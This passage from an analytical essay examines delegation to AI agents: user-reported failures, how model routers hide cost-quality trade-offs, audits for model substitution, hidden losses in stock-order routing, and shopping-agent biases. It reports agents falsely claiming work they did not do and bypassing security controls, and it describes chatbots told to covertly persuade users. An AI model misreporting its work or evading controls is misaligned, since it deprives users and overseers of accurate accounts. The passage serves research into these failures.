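These are shares of complaints, mostly from programmers, and don't show how often each failure occurs. To learn more about frequency, Mittal and colleagues showed 73 experienced users five descriptions of failures each and asked whether they had experienced them. Thirteen of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology said they had, compared with 1 of the 14 asked about exposed information.

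The users tended to expect more severe failures to be harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between severity and ease of noticing across the 23 types. The failures they considered both severe and hard to catch included bypassing a security control and reporting work that the agent had not done. False reports made up 10.3% of the failures on Reddit and more than half of the misrepresentation group. If Ruth judges her agent by its own messages, she will count a false "all three rooms booked" as a success until someone arrives in Lisbon and finds that a room wasn't booked.

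People who had experienced a failure rated it less severe than did people who had only imagined it, and were more willing to go on delegating. This apparent reversal of algorithm aversion occurred in a different situation from the forecasting studies, whose participants could only keep the model or drop it. A programmer can undo the damage and change her instructions. One of the 73 discarded an agent's unwanted changes, redid the work by hand, and began checking the changes themselves instead of relying on the agent's summary, yet rated the failure as only slightly serious. Mittal and colleagues also recruited frequent users, so their sample left out anyone who had stopped using agents because of a failure. And people can only report failures they noticed, which may explain why those who had experienced one thought it easier to notice.

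Users' memories of agent failures are a poor substitute for a record. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 users to recall a time when an agent had failed them, before showing them descriptions of types of failure. Only 36 described a specific failure of delegation. How often users recalled a type of failure was unrelated to how many reported experiencing it once they saw its description.

### Acceptance without trust

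We can't safely infer from all this use that people trust agents, or from their trust that the agents deserve it, because people also accept an agent's actions for reasons unrelated to its reliability.

Defaults are one such reason. When Anthropic collected its data on experience, Claude Code asked for approval unless the user changed the setting. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans. A new user on one of those plans who never opened the settings would have approved every action in July and almost none in September, without changing their opinion of the agent.

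People also delegate for convenience. Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, adopted auto mode because fatigue with permission requests was leading its engineers to bypass the checks altogether. They relied on the agent more because the requests were tiresome, so their reliance doesn't show whether they trusted it, distrusted it, or hadn't thought about it.

Habit weakens the evidence further, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose people approve 97% of safe requests, as Claude Code users do of requests in general, and 86.4% of dangerous ones, as Anthropic's paid testers did. If one request in 300 is dangerous, then about one in 337 approved requests is too, so approval adds very little information about whether a request is safe. The exact figure is only illustrative because the two rates come from different groups, but it suggests that a firm's approval counts are almost no evidence of confidence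 in its agent.

Satisfaction has a similar weakness, since a user can be content with a purchase because she never saw the better deal.

Reluctance to delegate is no better a guide to an agent's quality. Before the OpenClaw study, Pochampally and colleagues surveyed 64 students, of whom 6% preferred full delegation, 42% were comfortable sharing control with the system, and 33% wanted mostly manual control. These answers are useful to anyone designing an agent, but they don't measure how well it works.

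### Conditions for delegating

The fourth premise is about half right. People seem to recognise which actions would have serious consequences if done wrong, but they have much more trouble judging how often an agent gets them wrong. Delegation is safer when it depends less on people's estimates of the error rate, and five conditions would help reduce that dependence.

Reversibility limits the damage when trust is misplaced. The argument for it rests mostly on logic, and it holds only if someone notices the mistake in time. Only one small study provides evidence that people themselves decide what to delegate by whether it can be undone. Requiring approval for irreversible actions need not mean many interruptions. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible. The estimate came from Anthropic's own model, and nearly half of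 all the actions were in software engineering, so the share could be much higher for an agent that mainly sends emails and makes payments.

**Visible effects** give users a basis for trust. Users expect severe failures to be hard to see, and 15 of the 20 students asked for better previews. This is good evidence that users need better previews, but neither study tested whether previews help people catch mistakes or trust the right agents.

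An **override** has the strongest experimental support of the five, from three randomised studies with about 1,900 people. Those studies show that having some control makes people willing to use an imperfect algorithm. But an override protects the user only if she can see what to change and knows better than the agent.

**A record of success on the same task** is the most direct evidence of reliability, but a useful record has to be long. Suppose Ruth checks 30 bookings and finds no errors. An agent with a true error rate of 9.5% would still have about a one in 20 chance of completing all 30 without a mistake, so she can't rule out a rate that high with the usual 95% confidence. To rule out a rate of 1%, she would need about 300 faultless bookings. At one trip a month, that would take 25 years, and the agent would have changed many times. Her firm could get there sooner by running the agent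 on 300 past requests whose correct dates and prices it already knows. This would test for errors of fact, but not whether the client liked the invitation.

**Clear redress**, meaning a known way to recover a loss, has the least evidence. None of these experiments varied who would pay for a mistake. Lee and See note that people trust engineers they have never met because of the profession's training and regulation, which suggests that institutions can replace personal experience. If a card company reliably refunded bookings made for the wrong week, Ruth could delegate booking while knowing much less about the agent. But she would also have less reason to check the dates, and her colleagues could still miss the meeting even if she got a refund.

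## How automatic routing works and what makes it opaque

When Ruth asks her agent to compare two hotels' cancellation terms, a program she never sees, called a *router*, may first choose which language model will read them. If it chooses a weak model, she may get a wrong answer. The argument's fifth premise depends on people being able to see such errors and the conflicts of interest behind them. With routing, whether they can depends on what the company that runs the router (its operator) shows them.

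### How a router chooses

*A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (2024) describes a method with five steps.

1. The router reads the request.
2. It estimates how good each model's answer would be, without running any of the models.
3. It estimates what each answer would cost.
4. It multiplies the cost by a weight and subtracts the result from the estimated quality.
5. It sends the request to the model with the highest score.

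The score is

q − λc

where q is the estimated quality, from 0 to 1, c is the estimated cost, and λ (lambda) is how much quality the operator will give up to save one cent. Suppose the operator has two models.

| | Quality | Cost | Score if λ = 0.005 | Score if λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 10 cents | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Model B | 0.80 | 1 cent | 0.795 | 0.78 |

The router picks model A at the lower weight and model B at the higher one. The two models tie when λ is about 0.011. The operator can raise λ past that point at any time, and Ruth's screen will look the same. At a million requests a day, switching from A to B would save the operator $90,000 daily. If quality means the chance of a correct answer, Ruth's error rate would double from 10% to 20%. She would have to mark about 200 answers from before the change and 200 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting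 the increase with an ordinary statistical test.

An operator can also set a minimum average quality and choose the cheapest routing that meets it. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) gives a typical minimum of 95–99% of the best model's quality. With the two models above, a minimum of 95% would let the operator send 45% of requests to B, cutting the average cost from 10 cents to about 6. But the minimum applies to the average over all requests, so all of Ruth's requests could be among those sent to B.

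The method also fails if the quality estimates are wrong. If B's real quality on hotel contracts is 0.50 but the router estimates 0.80, the router will still choose B at the higher weight. *Switchcraft* (2026) tested a router for agents that use software tools on 9,746 requests. In 6.6% of them, the router picked a model that failed when another would have succeeded. In 52.2%, it picked a model that succeeded but cost more than necessary. A user would not have noticed the overspending and would have attributed the avoidable failures to the limits of the technology.

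### Five things a user may not see

Routing can hide five different things from Ruth.

| What is hidden | In the example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The option chosen | Whether A or B answered | The model's name next to the answer |
| The criterion | How the router estimates quality, and the size of λ | A statement of what counts and how much |
| The interest served | Whether Ruth or the operator keeps the 9 cents | The operator's prices, costs and commissions |
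| The possibility of an override | Whether Ruth can insist on A | A visible menu or button |
| The alternative | What A would have answered | Running the request on both models |

Revealing one of these doesn't necessarily reveal the others. If Ruth sees that B answered, she still doesn't know whether the router chose it because her question was easy or because B was cheap. She may be able to override the router but never do it, because she doesn't know that A would have caught a clause B missed. Even the operator usually doesn't know how the alternative would have answered, since finding out means paying for both answers.

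Opacity is different from complexity. The formula above is simple, but Ruth can't see how the router applies it if the operator doesn't disclose λ. The part of a router that estimates quality may be too complex for anyone to interpret, but Ruth can still learn that B is bad at contracts if the screen shows which model answered, what it cost and a button for trying the other one.

Trade secrecy justifies withholding some information, but perhaps less than operators want. An operator could keep the design of its estimator secret and still disclose which model answered and that cost affected the choice. Publishing everything except λ, the operator's weighting of cost against quality, wouldn't help much, because a router's published test score means little to a user who doesn't know that weighting. *LLMRouter* (2026) compared 11 routers and found that one ranked first on general language tasks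 when only quality counted, but tenth when cost counted most.

### When the operator and the user want different models

In *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs*, Mahmood (2026) analyses routing as a game between an operator and a subscriber. The subscriber pays a flat fee, so each further request takes only her time. If a model fails, she tries again or gives up. The operator pays for the computation on every try and loses future revenue if she gives up and cancels. The figures below are invented to fit this game.

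| | Fast model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success on each try | 50% | 90% |
| Ruth's wait for each try | 1 minute | 1.5 minutes |
| Operator's cost for each try | 1 cent | 10 cents |
| Ruth's average wait until success | 2 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Operator's average cost until success | 2 cents | 11 cents |

Ruth would be better off with the reasoning model, but the operator would benefit from giving her the fast one. If she needs the answer enough to keep trying with either model, the operator loses nothing by choosing the fast one. Mahmood also shows that when subscribers are unlikely to cancel, an operator can profit from deliberately slowing its models, because people then give up sooner and use less computation.

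This result concerns incentives and is not evidence of what any company does. It assumes a single operator, and competition would make cancellation a greater threat. It also assumes that the subscriber knows the routing policy. In practice, as Mahmood notes, a subscriber may see which model answered but not how often each model succeeds, so Ruth could blame her own question for the extra try.

### ChatGPT's router in 2025

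ChatGPT users once chose from a long menu of models, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a "very confusing mess" (Goldman, 2025, *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*). In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and replaced the menu with a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the router chose a model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, whether it needed tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on information such as when users switched models, which answers they preferred and whether the answers were correct. OpenAI did not list cost among the router's criteria, although users who reached their usage limits got smaller models.

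OpenAI also removed the older models without warning. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes users who lost working routines built around one model, users who had grown attached to a model's personality, and users who suspected that the router was sending them to cheaper models. Outsiders could not check which models the router was using. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist whose lab studies routers, told Goldman he believed the router sometimes sent parts of one request to different models, but he could not confirm it.

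Within days, OpenAI reversed much of this. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reports that the company added manual modes, brought back GPT-4o (the most popular of the removed models) for paying users, and let people see which model had answered by hovering over the "Regenerate" button. Users still could not see how the router weighed speed, quality and cost.

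Altman's figures count against the suspicion that the router favors cheaper models, at least on average. He said that the use of reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. But someone who had always picked a reasoning model by hand could still have received one less often under the router, especially before OpenAI raised the limits on its use.

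In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a second kind of routing. When a conversation became sensitive or emotional, ChatGPT could switch to a model that OpenAI considered better suited to it. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch applied to individual messages and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). Users therefore had to suspect a switch before they would think to ask. Many paying users were furious at losing the model they had selected, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*.

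On December 11, OpenAI ended automatic switching to reasoning models for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. They would get the fast GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected "Thinking". In a release note quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI defaults free users to cheapest model to cut back on costs*, OpenAI said it wanted to "maximize choice". The Decoder, drawing on Wired's reporting, gives two other possible reasons: the reasoning models cost more to run, and, according to a source, the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day because reasoning could take minutes.

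If the source was right, OpenAI considered the effect on daily visits when setting its routing policy, which few users would have guessed. The change also shows that more transparency can come with worse answers. Free users could be surer which model they were getting, but those who never opened the menu lost the reasoning model on hard questions. Almost none of them had chosen it before the router was introduced. The change also ended the routing of these users' messages when they showed signs of distress. OpenAI justified this by citing GPT-5.2 Instant's better results on safety tests.

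### What ChatGPT discloses in late 2026

OpenAI has since given paying users more direct control. By mid-2026, they could turn automatic switching on or off, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) reports that in August, OpenAI began using one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for both quick replies and longer reasoning. A September 14 entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announces the end of automatic switching to reasoning for Plus and Pro subscribers.

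By November, most paying users chose a level of thinking on a slider. OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists GPT-6 Sol as the model for every level from "Instant" to "Extra High", and GPT-6 Astra for "Pro". Business customers have a setting that lets ChatGPT add thinking automatically.

Some routing remains. A subscriber to the $200 plan who uses up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro moves automatically to GPT-5.6 at medium effort. Someone who reaches a limit on thinking may get "another available model", which the help page doesn't name. In July, OpenAI introduced a fallback model that did not appear in the menu.

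OpenAI is less clear about switching for safety. In September, it told Plus and Pro users that ChatGPT could still switch automatically for safety. The October version of the help page repeated this, but the sentence was gone by November, so readers can't be sure whether the switching continues. Free users can't easily tell which model they normally get, because OpenAI's October release notes list GPT-6 Luna and the November help page lists GPT-5.6 Luna.

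Users also learn less from a model's name than they did in 2025. OpenAI explains in *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* that moving to a higher effort should feel like the same model taking more time. A user who sets the slider to "Medium" doesn't know how much computation that setting uses. OpenAI could reduce the amount without changing the label, much as an operator could raise λ without changing Ruth's screen.

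### The case for hidden routing

A model menu is a decision point, but most people make little use of it. The Decoder observes that most ChatGPT users don't know its models have different abilities, and that those who do often can't tell which suits a question. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* reports that users largely ignored the model switcher. A router could give these people a better model without asking them anything, and Altman's figures suggest that OpenAI's router often did.

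A company can remove the model menu and still label each answer with the model that produced it. Platformer argues that AI companies should offer control or, where they can't, transparency, because users have no reason to trust a company to choose for them when it gains from choosing the cheapest option. A label doesn't interrupt anyone, and a user who sees the fast model handle a hard question may stop asking for the slow one. Most users would probably ignore the label, as they ignored the menu, but a few could notice a change that affects everyone.

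Routing also saves a lot of computation. With an earlier set of eight models, *Switchcraft*'s router got 82.7% of tasks right, against 83.2% for the best single model, at 88% lower cost. In *LLMRouter*'s tests, always using the largest model cost the most and produced only middling results, because smaller models solved many requests that the largest one failed. These are good reasons to route, but the savings come from the choice of model, so showing users that choice would barely reduce them.

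*IPR* (2025) describes a router that lets the user state how much quality she will give up relative to the best model available, then picks the cheapest model within that tolerance. With the earlier figures, a tolerance of 0.05 would get Ruth model A, and a tolerance of 0.15 would get her model B. Under a flat fee, though, she has no reason to set a tolerance above zero, so the operator would have to charge for better answers or ration them. An allowance of slow answers, like the ones ChatGPT has, rations them openly and lets her use them on the questions she cares about.

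Safety routing is harder to make visible and optional. A person in distress is unlikely to select a more careful model, and a person looking for dangerous instructions would switch the routing off. This justifies withholding the override in some conversations, but whether it also justifies not telling the user about the switch depends on the case. Immediate notice could help someone seeking dangerous instructions learn which wording triggers the switch, but this is hardly a concern with a subscriber writing about a bereavement. OpenAI could tell that subscriber when it switches models, and could publish how often it does so and for which kinds of conversation.

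### Auditing which model answered

A business that pays for a named model through an *API*, an interface that lets its software send requests to the model, usually gets back only text. The seller could answer some requests with a cheaper model and bill for the better one. Customers can sometimes test whether what a company says about its service is true.

In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), the auditor collects answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets could have come from the same source. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines this and other methods. Several of its tests involve *quantized* models, compressed copies that store the model's numbers less precisely and cost less to run.

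| Method | What it can detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier on each model's style | About 98% accuracy between different models in earlier research | About 50%, or chance, for a compressed copy |
| Ask the model what it is | Usually its family and developer | A hidden instruction can make it give a false name |
| Compare two samples of answers | Some complete substitutions | No better than chance if a fifth of answers come from a compressed copy |
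| Give it standard test questions | A much weaker model | The seller can recognise the questions and use the real model for them |
| Compare the probabilities it gives to words | Even small changes to the model | The seller must reveal the probabilities, and the auditor needs a copy of the model |
| Run the model on secure hardware that certifies it | Any change to the certified software or model | The seller has to adopt it |

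The secure hardware reduced output by less than 3% when the system was handling 64 requests at once, so speed is not much of an obstacle to using it. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method could reliably catch a determined seller.

*API-TAIL* (2026) improves on the earlier software tests. Honest sellers run the same model with different settings, often without documenting them, and a simple test can mistake this for cheating. Different settings tend to shift all the answers together, while a substitute model produces individual answers that stand out.

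1. The auditor sends 200 prompts to the service and runs its answers through a copy of the advertised model.
2. For each answer, the auditor calculates z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ². The sums run over the answer's tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Here s measures how improbable a token was under the advertised model, H is the average value of s that the model would produce at that point, and σ² is its variance. A large z marks an answer that the advertised model would rarely write.
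3. The auditor adjusts one setting, the temperature, which controls how varied a model's word choices are, until the scores for the whole batch centre on zero.
4. The auditor counts the answers that still have a z above 3 and flags the service if there are more than honest settings would normally produce.

On 26 services that the researchers classed as honest, the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When they replaced 10% of answers with another model's, the audit detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 tests, with a median of 99%. The requests cost less than 16 cents per audit. But in one test, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the detection rate was zero with 10% of answers replaced and only 7% with a quarter replaced.

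If cheating is rare, even a small false alarm rate can make an audit flag more honest services than cheating ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 services cheat by replacing a tenth of their answers. At the median detection rate, the audit would catch about 50 of them, but at the highest false alarm rate it would also flag 66 honest services. Repeating the audit might not clear those 66 if their unusual settings trigger a false alarm each time.

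Some sellers appear to serve a different model from the one they advertise. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the official service is unavailable. They found 17 such services in use across 187 research papers and tested 24 models sold by three of them. Eleven of the 24 failed a test that identifies a model by its characteristic answers. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a match with another model supports a finding of substitution but does not prove it or show intent, and they do not extend the result to the other 14 services. The result is even weaker evidence about official sellers, which have a reputation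 to lose.

These audits would do little to help Ruth. *API-TAIL* requires a copy of the advertised model, and OpenAI does not release copies of the models behind ChatGPT. An audit also needs a specific claim to test, such as a seller's claim that it serves a particular model. An operator that promises only to pick a suitable model can send every request to B without contradicting that promise. Ruth could run the same hotel contract through both models and compare the answers herself, but then she would be doing the work she had handed to the agent.

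## Losses that users do not notice

Ruth can't know what a model missed in her hotel contract unless she runs the contract through a second one. The same is true of most of what her agent does. When it books a room in Lisbon for £140, she can check that the dates are right and the bed is comfortable, but she won't learn from this whether an equally good room was available for £120.

The economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni described this kind of problem in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). Buyers can judge some qualities before they pay, such as the colour of a coat, and others once they use the product, such as the taste of a tin of tuna. Darby and Karni added *credence* qualities, which buyers can't judge even afterwards without great expense. Their example was the removal of an appendix, after which the patient feels the same whether or not it was diseased. Economists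 now use the term *credence goods* for things like car repairs, whose most important qualities are credence qualities.

A delegated choice can be a credence good even if the thing chosen is not. Ruth can judge the hotel by staying there, but she can't judge how well the agent chose it without knowing about the rooms it passed over. Booking more often won't reveal the problem if the agent overpays every time, because after a year of rooms at £140 she will take £140 to be the going rate. To detect the overpayment, she would need someone else to choose a room from the same request at the same moment. Researchers have made this kind of comparison on a large scale with orders for shares.

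### The same order through six accounts

When a small investor in the United States buys shares through an app, a broker chooses where to send the order. The broker usually sends it to a *wholesaler*, a trading firm that fills orders itself instead of passing them to a stock exchange. The wholesaler has to match the best price on the exchanges and usually improves on it slightly. Suppose the best exchange prices are $258.80 for sellers and $258.90 for buyers. One customer may pay $258.89 and another $258.85. Both paid less than the exchange price, but neither knows what the other paid.

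In *The "Actual Retail Price" of Equity Trades* (2025), Schwarz, Barber and colleagues measured such differences with 85,000 market orders, which trade at once at the best price available. They placed identical buy orders at the same time through six accounts at five brokers, then sold the shares about half an hour later. Most orders were for around $100. The table shows the average cost of buying and then selling, compared with trading at the midpoint between the two quoted prices. It excludes commissions, which only the last account charged.

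| Account | Cost of buying and selling | Wholesalers' payment to the broker, per share |
|---|---|---|
| TD Ameritrade | 0.07% | 0.10 cents |
| E-Trade | 0.20% | 0.18 cents |
| Fidelity | 0.23% | None |
| Robinhood | 0.31% | 0.22 cents |
| Interactive Brokers Lite | 0.44% | Not available |
| Interactive Brokers Pro | 0.46% | None |

The gap between the first account and the last is 39 cents on a $100 order. *Study finds ‘astonishing’ differences in brokers’ pricing of stock trades* (Miller, 2022) gives the average retail trade as $8,000, on which the gap would be about $31. The $31 figure is an extrapolation, but Schwarz and colleagues found much the same pattern in a smaller number of orders of up to $5,000. Schwarz told Miller that the difference was "huge, and nobody knows it".

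These customers may still have been better off for delegating. Even the most expensive account cost less than trading at the quoted prices, which would have cost 0.62%, and most brokers had dropped their commissions by 2019. A hidden loss is measured against what a better agent would have achieved, so it can occur even when delegating saves money overall. It is then harder to notice, because customers see their costs fall.

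### Why the prices differed

Wholesalers pay many brokers for sending them orders, a practice known as *payment for order flow*. In the table, brokers who took these payments did not consistently get worse prices for their customers. Fidelity took no payments on these orders, but its customers paid slightly more than E-Trade's, and the most expensive account involved none either. The payments were also small, at a tenth or a fifth of a cent per share, while wholesalers improved on the quoted price by three to eight cents.

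The choice of wholesaler did not explain much of the price difference either. When Schwarz and colleagues compared matching orders at TD Ameritrade and Robinhood, TD Ameritrade's customers did better by 22.5% of the gap between the quoted bid and ask prices. The difference was just as large when both orders had gone to the same wholesaler. Wholesalers were giving different prices for the same trade depending on which broker sent it. A router can disclose which option it chose more easily than anything else it might hide, but here customers could have learned almost nothing about the price from the wholesaler's name.

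Schwarz and colleagues think prices may differ between brokers partly because of each broker's other customers. A wholesaler loses money to people who buy just before a price rises, whether they are acting on information or following a crowd, so it may offer worse prices to a broker with many such customers. In the experiment, prices changed with the balance of buying and selling in the minute around each order, by about as much as they differed between brokers. But the researchers couldn't observe each broker's full set of orders, so this evidence is only suggestive.

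Large payments can still do harm. In December 2020, Robinhood agreed to pay $65 million to settle charges by the SEC (2020), without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC found that Robinhood's unusually high payment rates were a major reason its customers got worse prices than other brokers' customers, and that they lost $34.1 million even after counting the commissions they saved. For several months, Robinhood's website had claimed that its prices matched or beat its competitors'. The conduct took place between 2015 and 2019, before Schwarz and colleagues began trading, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

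An agent can lose its user money even without a conflict of interest. Ruth's agent could overpay because its maker earns commission, but it could also overpay when no commission is involved, and a rule against commissions would not prevent the second loss.

### Brokers that hardly changed their routing

Some losses go unnoticed because nobody checks. Huang, Jorion and colleagues (2024), in *Who Is Minding the Store?*, extended the experiment to about 150,000 trades and compared the wholesalers that each broker used. The gap between each broker's most and least expensive wholesalers ranged from 42% to 151% of that broker's average cost. The gap persisted, so a broker could have used last month's prices to predict this month's.

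Four of the six brokers in the study hardly changed their routing in response. They even tended to send more orders to the more expensive of the four largest wholesalers. Fidelity sent around 40% of the researchers' orders to Citadel, which gave them the worst average prices of the four. Robinhood and Interactive Brokers, which choose a wholesaler stock by stock, did move orders towards cheaper firms.

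Huang and colleagues then simulated a simple alternative, in which a broker sends every order to whichever wholesaler was cheapest the month before. Trading costs fell by 34% on average. They fell by 33% to 60% at the four unresponsive brokers, and by 8% to 14% at the other two. These figures overstate what a real broker could achieve, because the simulation assumes that wholesalers' prices would stay the same however many orders they received. Brokers also have reasons to keep several wholesalers, such as in case one has an outage. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that moving every order to one wholesaler is unrealistic, but expect even partial shifts to save a lot.

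A broker that doesn't switch also gives wholesalers a reason to charge more. In the simplest version of Huang and colleagues' model, two wholesalers compete for one broker's orders, and each sets its price at

f + s(1 + σ)/3

where f is its own cost of filling an order, σ is its existing share of the broker's orders, and s measures how costly or troublesome the broker finds it to move orders elsewhere. Suppose f is 10% of the gap between the quoted prices, s is 0.3, and the wholesalers have 70% and 30% of the orders. The larger charges 27% and the smaller 23%. If the broker finds switching half as hard, the prices drop to 18.5% and 16.5%. The larger wholesaler charges more in both cases because it has more to gain from its existing orders than from winning new ones. By the same logic, hotels could raise their prices if they learned that Ruth's agent keeps booking the same few chains.

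Ernst and colleagues, whose work Huang and colleagues discuss, however, found that brokers do respond to wholesalers' prices. Their records came from three brokers that volunteered them, and such brokers may be more diligent than others. But their data also covered larger orders, whereas nearly all of Huang and colleagues' trades were for fewer than 100 shares. Some brokers may watch large orders closely and neglect small ones.

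### Bargaining with a weaker model

Brokers' customers have little to compare their results with, but people in an Anthropic experiment could see several results side by side. In December 2025, *Project Deal* (2026) recruited 69 Anthropic employees to trade their belongings through Claude agents. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Each agent had $100 to spend. Once bargaining began, nobody could approve or stop a deal.

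Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model, instead. The employees didn't know that the models differed. One of the all-Opus markets was the real one. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then exchanged the goods.

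For the same item, an Opus agent earned sellers $2.68 more than a Haiku agent and saved buyers $2.45. Each difference was roughly an eighth of the average price of about $20. In one case, the same buyer and seller traded the same broken folding bike for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. Telling the agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference, so a person with the weaker model could not make up for it with tougher instructions.

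People didn't seem to notice the losses. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Opus users were slightly more satisfied with their deals, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the survey, people also saw what their agents had bought and sold in all four markets and ranked the results. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 the Haiku results.

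The price differences are better evidence than the rankings. A split of 17 to 11 is consistent with people choosing at random, but also with a real preference for Opus. If 70% of people preferred the stronger model's results, a sample of 28 would show a statistically significant preference only about half the time. The fairness scale is also flawed because its two ends stood for unfairness to opposite sides, so deals that were unfair in different directions could average out at 4. The bundles also contained different goods, so someone might sensibly prefer the lamp that Haiku bought to the chair that Opus bought, whatever the prices.

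The participants were also volunteers from Anthropic, which makes the agents, and they traded cheap goods with colleagues. Eight of the 69 never started the survey. Opus may have found better opportunities as well as bargaining better, which would exaggerate its effect on price. Anthropic charges more for the stronger model, so it benefits from evidence that model strength matters. The differences might be larger or smaller in a market where strangers trade with money at stake.

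One employee did notice that his agent had mistakenly bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. He could see the mistake as soon as he picked up the snowboard, whereas the seller of the $38 bike learned about the missing $27 only because Anthropic had run the sale more than once.

### Position, speed and endorsements

Agents can also lose money for their users by responding to things unrelated to a product's quality. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the positions, prices, ratings and labels at random, then asked three models to choose a product for a typical person. The first two rows of the table show how each label affected how often the model chose a product that it would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

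| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| With an "Overall Pick" label from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Price rise offset by a move to the top row | About 100% | About 100% | 17% |

The last row means that Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 were about as likely to choose a £100 lamp in the top row as an otherwise identical £50 lamp below it. Claude Sonnet 4 was about five times as likely to choose a product in the middle of the top row as the same product in the bottom right corner. The models avoided products labelled as advertisements, so a shop that sells places in the top row without labelling them would get the benefit of the position and avoid the penalty. Telling the models to ignore position had little effect. They also kept their preferences when they received a plain list of products with no page layout.

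*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents negotiated with agents for restaurants and building contractors. The customers' agents took the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and almost never took the third. A fast reply helped a business 10 to 30 times as much as a better offer. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the value customers got from their purchases fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. A search of 100 hotels would have been a bad sign in this market, even though it might make Ruth feel safer.

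The two studies found different effects of position. Bansal and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose almost evenly among three identical businesses wherever they came in the list. The bias evidently depends on the setting, so a test in one shop does not reliably predict behaviour in another. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since released much more capable ones, which may do better. But an upgrade can also just change the bias. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to the top. *PriceBench* (2026), a test for booking agents, therefore checks whether an agent is sensitive to order before measuring its preferences.

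### Deliberate steering

The biases above are accidents of training, but a company can also tell its agent to promote certain products. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored" and promoted them in five different ways. People who noticed any promotion named the books they thought were promoted. Their detection score in the table is the share of those books that really were promoted, and everyone else scored zero.

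| How the shop promoted the books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

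People chose sponsored books nearly three times as often when the chatbot tried to persuade them as when they used ordinary search. The label and warning together made no statistically significant difference to what people chose, even though these people had been told that the chatbot would promote some books.

It is less clear what they lost. Salvi and colleagues later offered everyone a dollar in place of the book, and people who had faced persuasion kept their books about as often as the others. When they learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by only about five percentage points. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the rest. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) warns against treating the product someone picks as a measure of how much they benefit. In a real shop, though, the sponsors would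 be the sellers who could afford to pay, and they might recover the cost through higher prices. People in the book study also made the final choice themselves, and they would have had even less chance to resist if an agent had made it for them.

Sales figures have the same ambiguity. Bartholomew and Becher note that Mastercard advertises 15% to 20% more purchases per visit with its AI shopping assistant than with ordinary search. The assistant may be helping people find what they want, or persuading them to buy things they don't.

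Users have some defence if they know to ask for a comparison table. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that a short request for one removed the effect of sponsorship on recommendations in all twelve models tested, although harmful sponsored products remained a problem. Perhaps this works better than telling a model to ignore position because it gives the model a different task and shows the user the options. But Ruth has to read the table, which restores part of the decision point she had removed.

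### Bringing the losses to light

Ruth shouldn't have to detect all this alone. Four remedies could help her, and the stock market has some experience of each.

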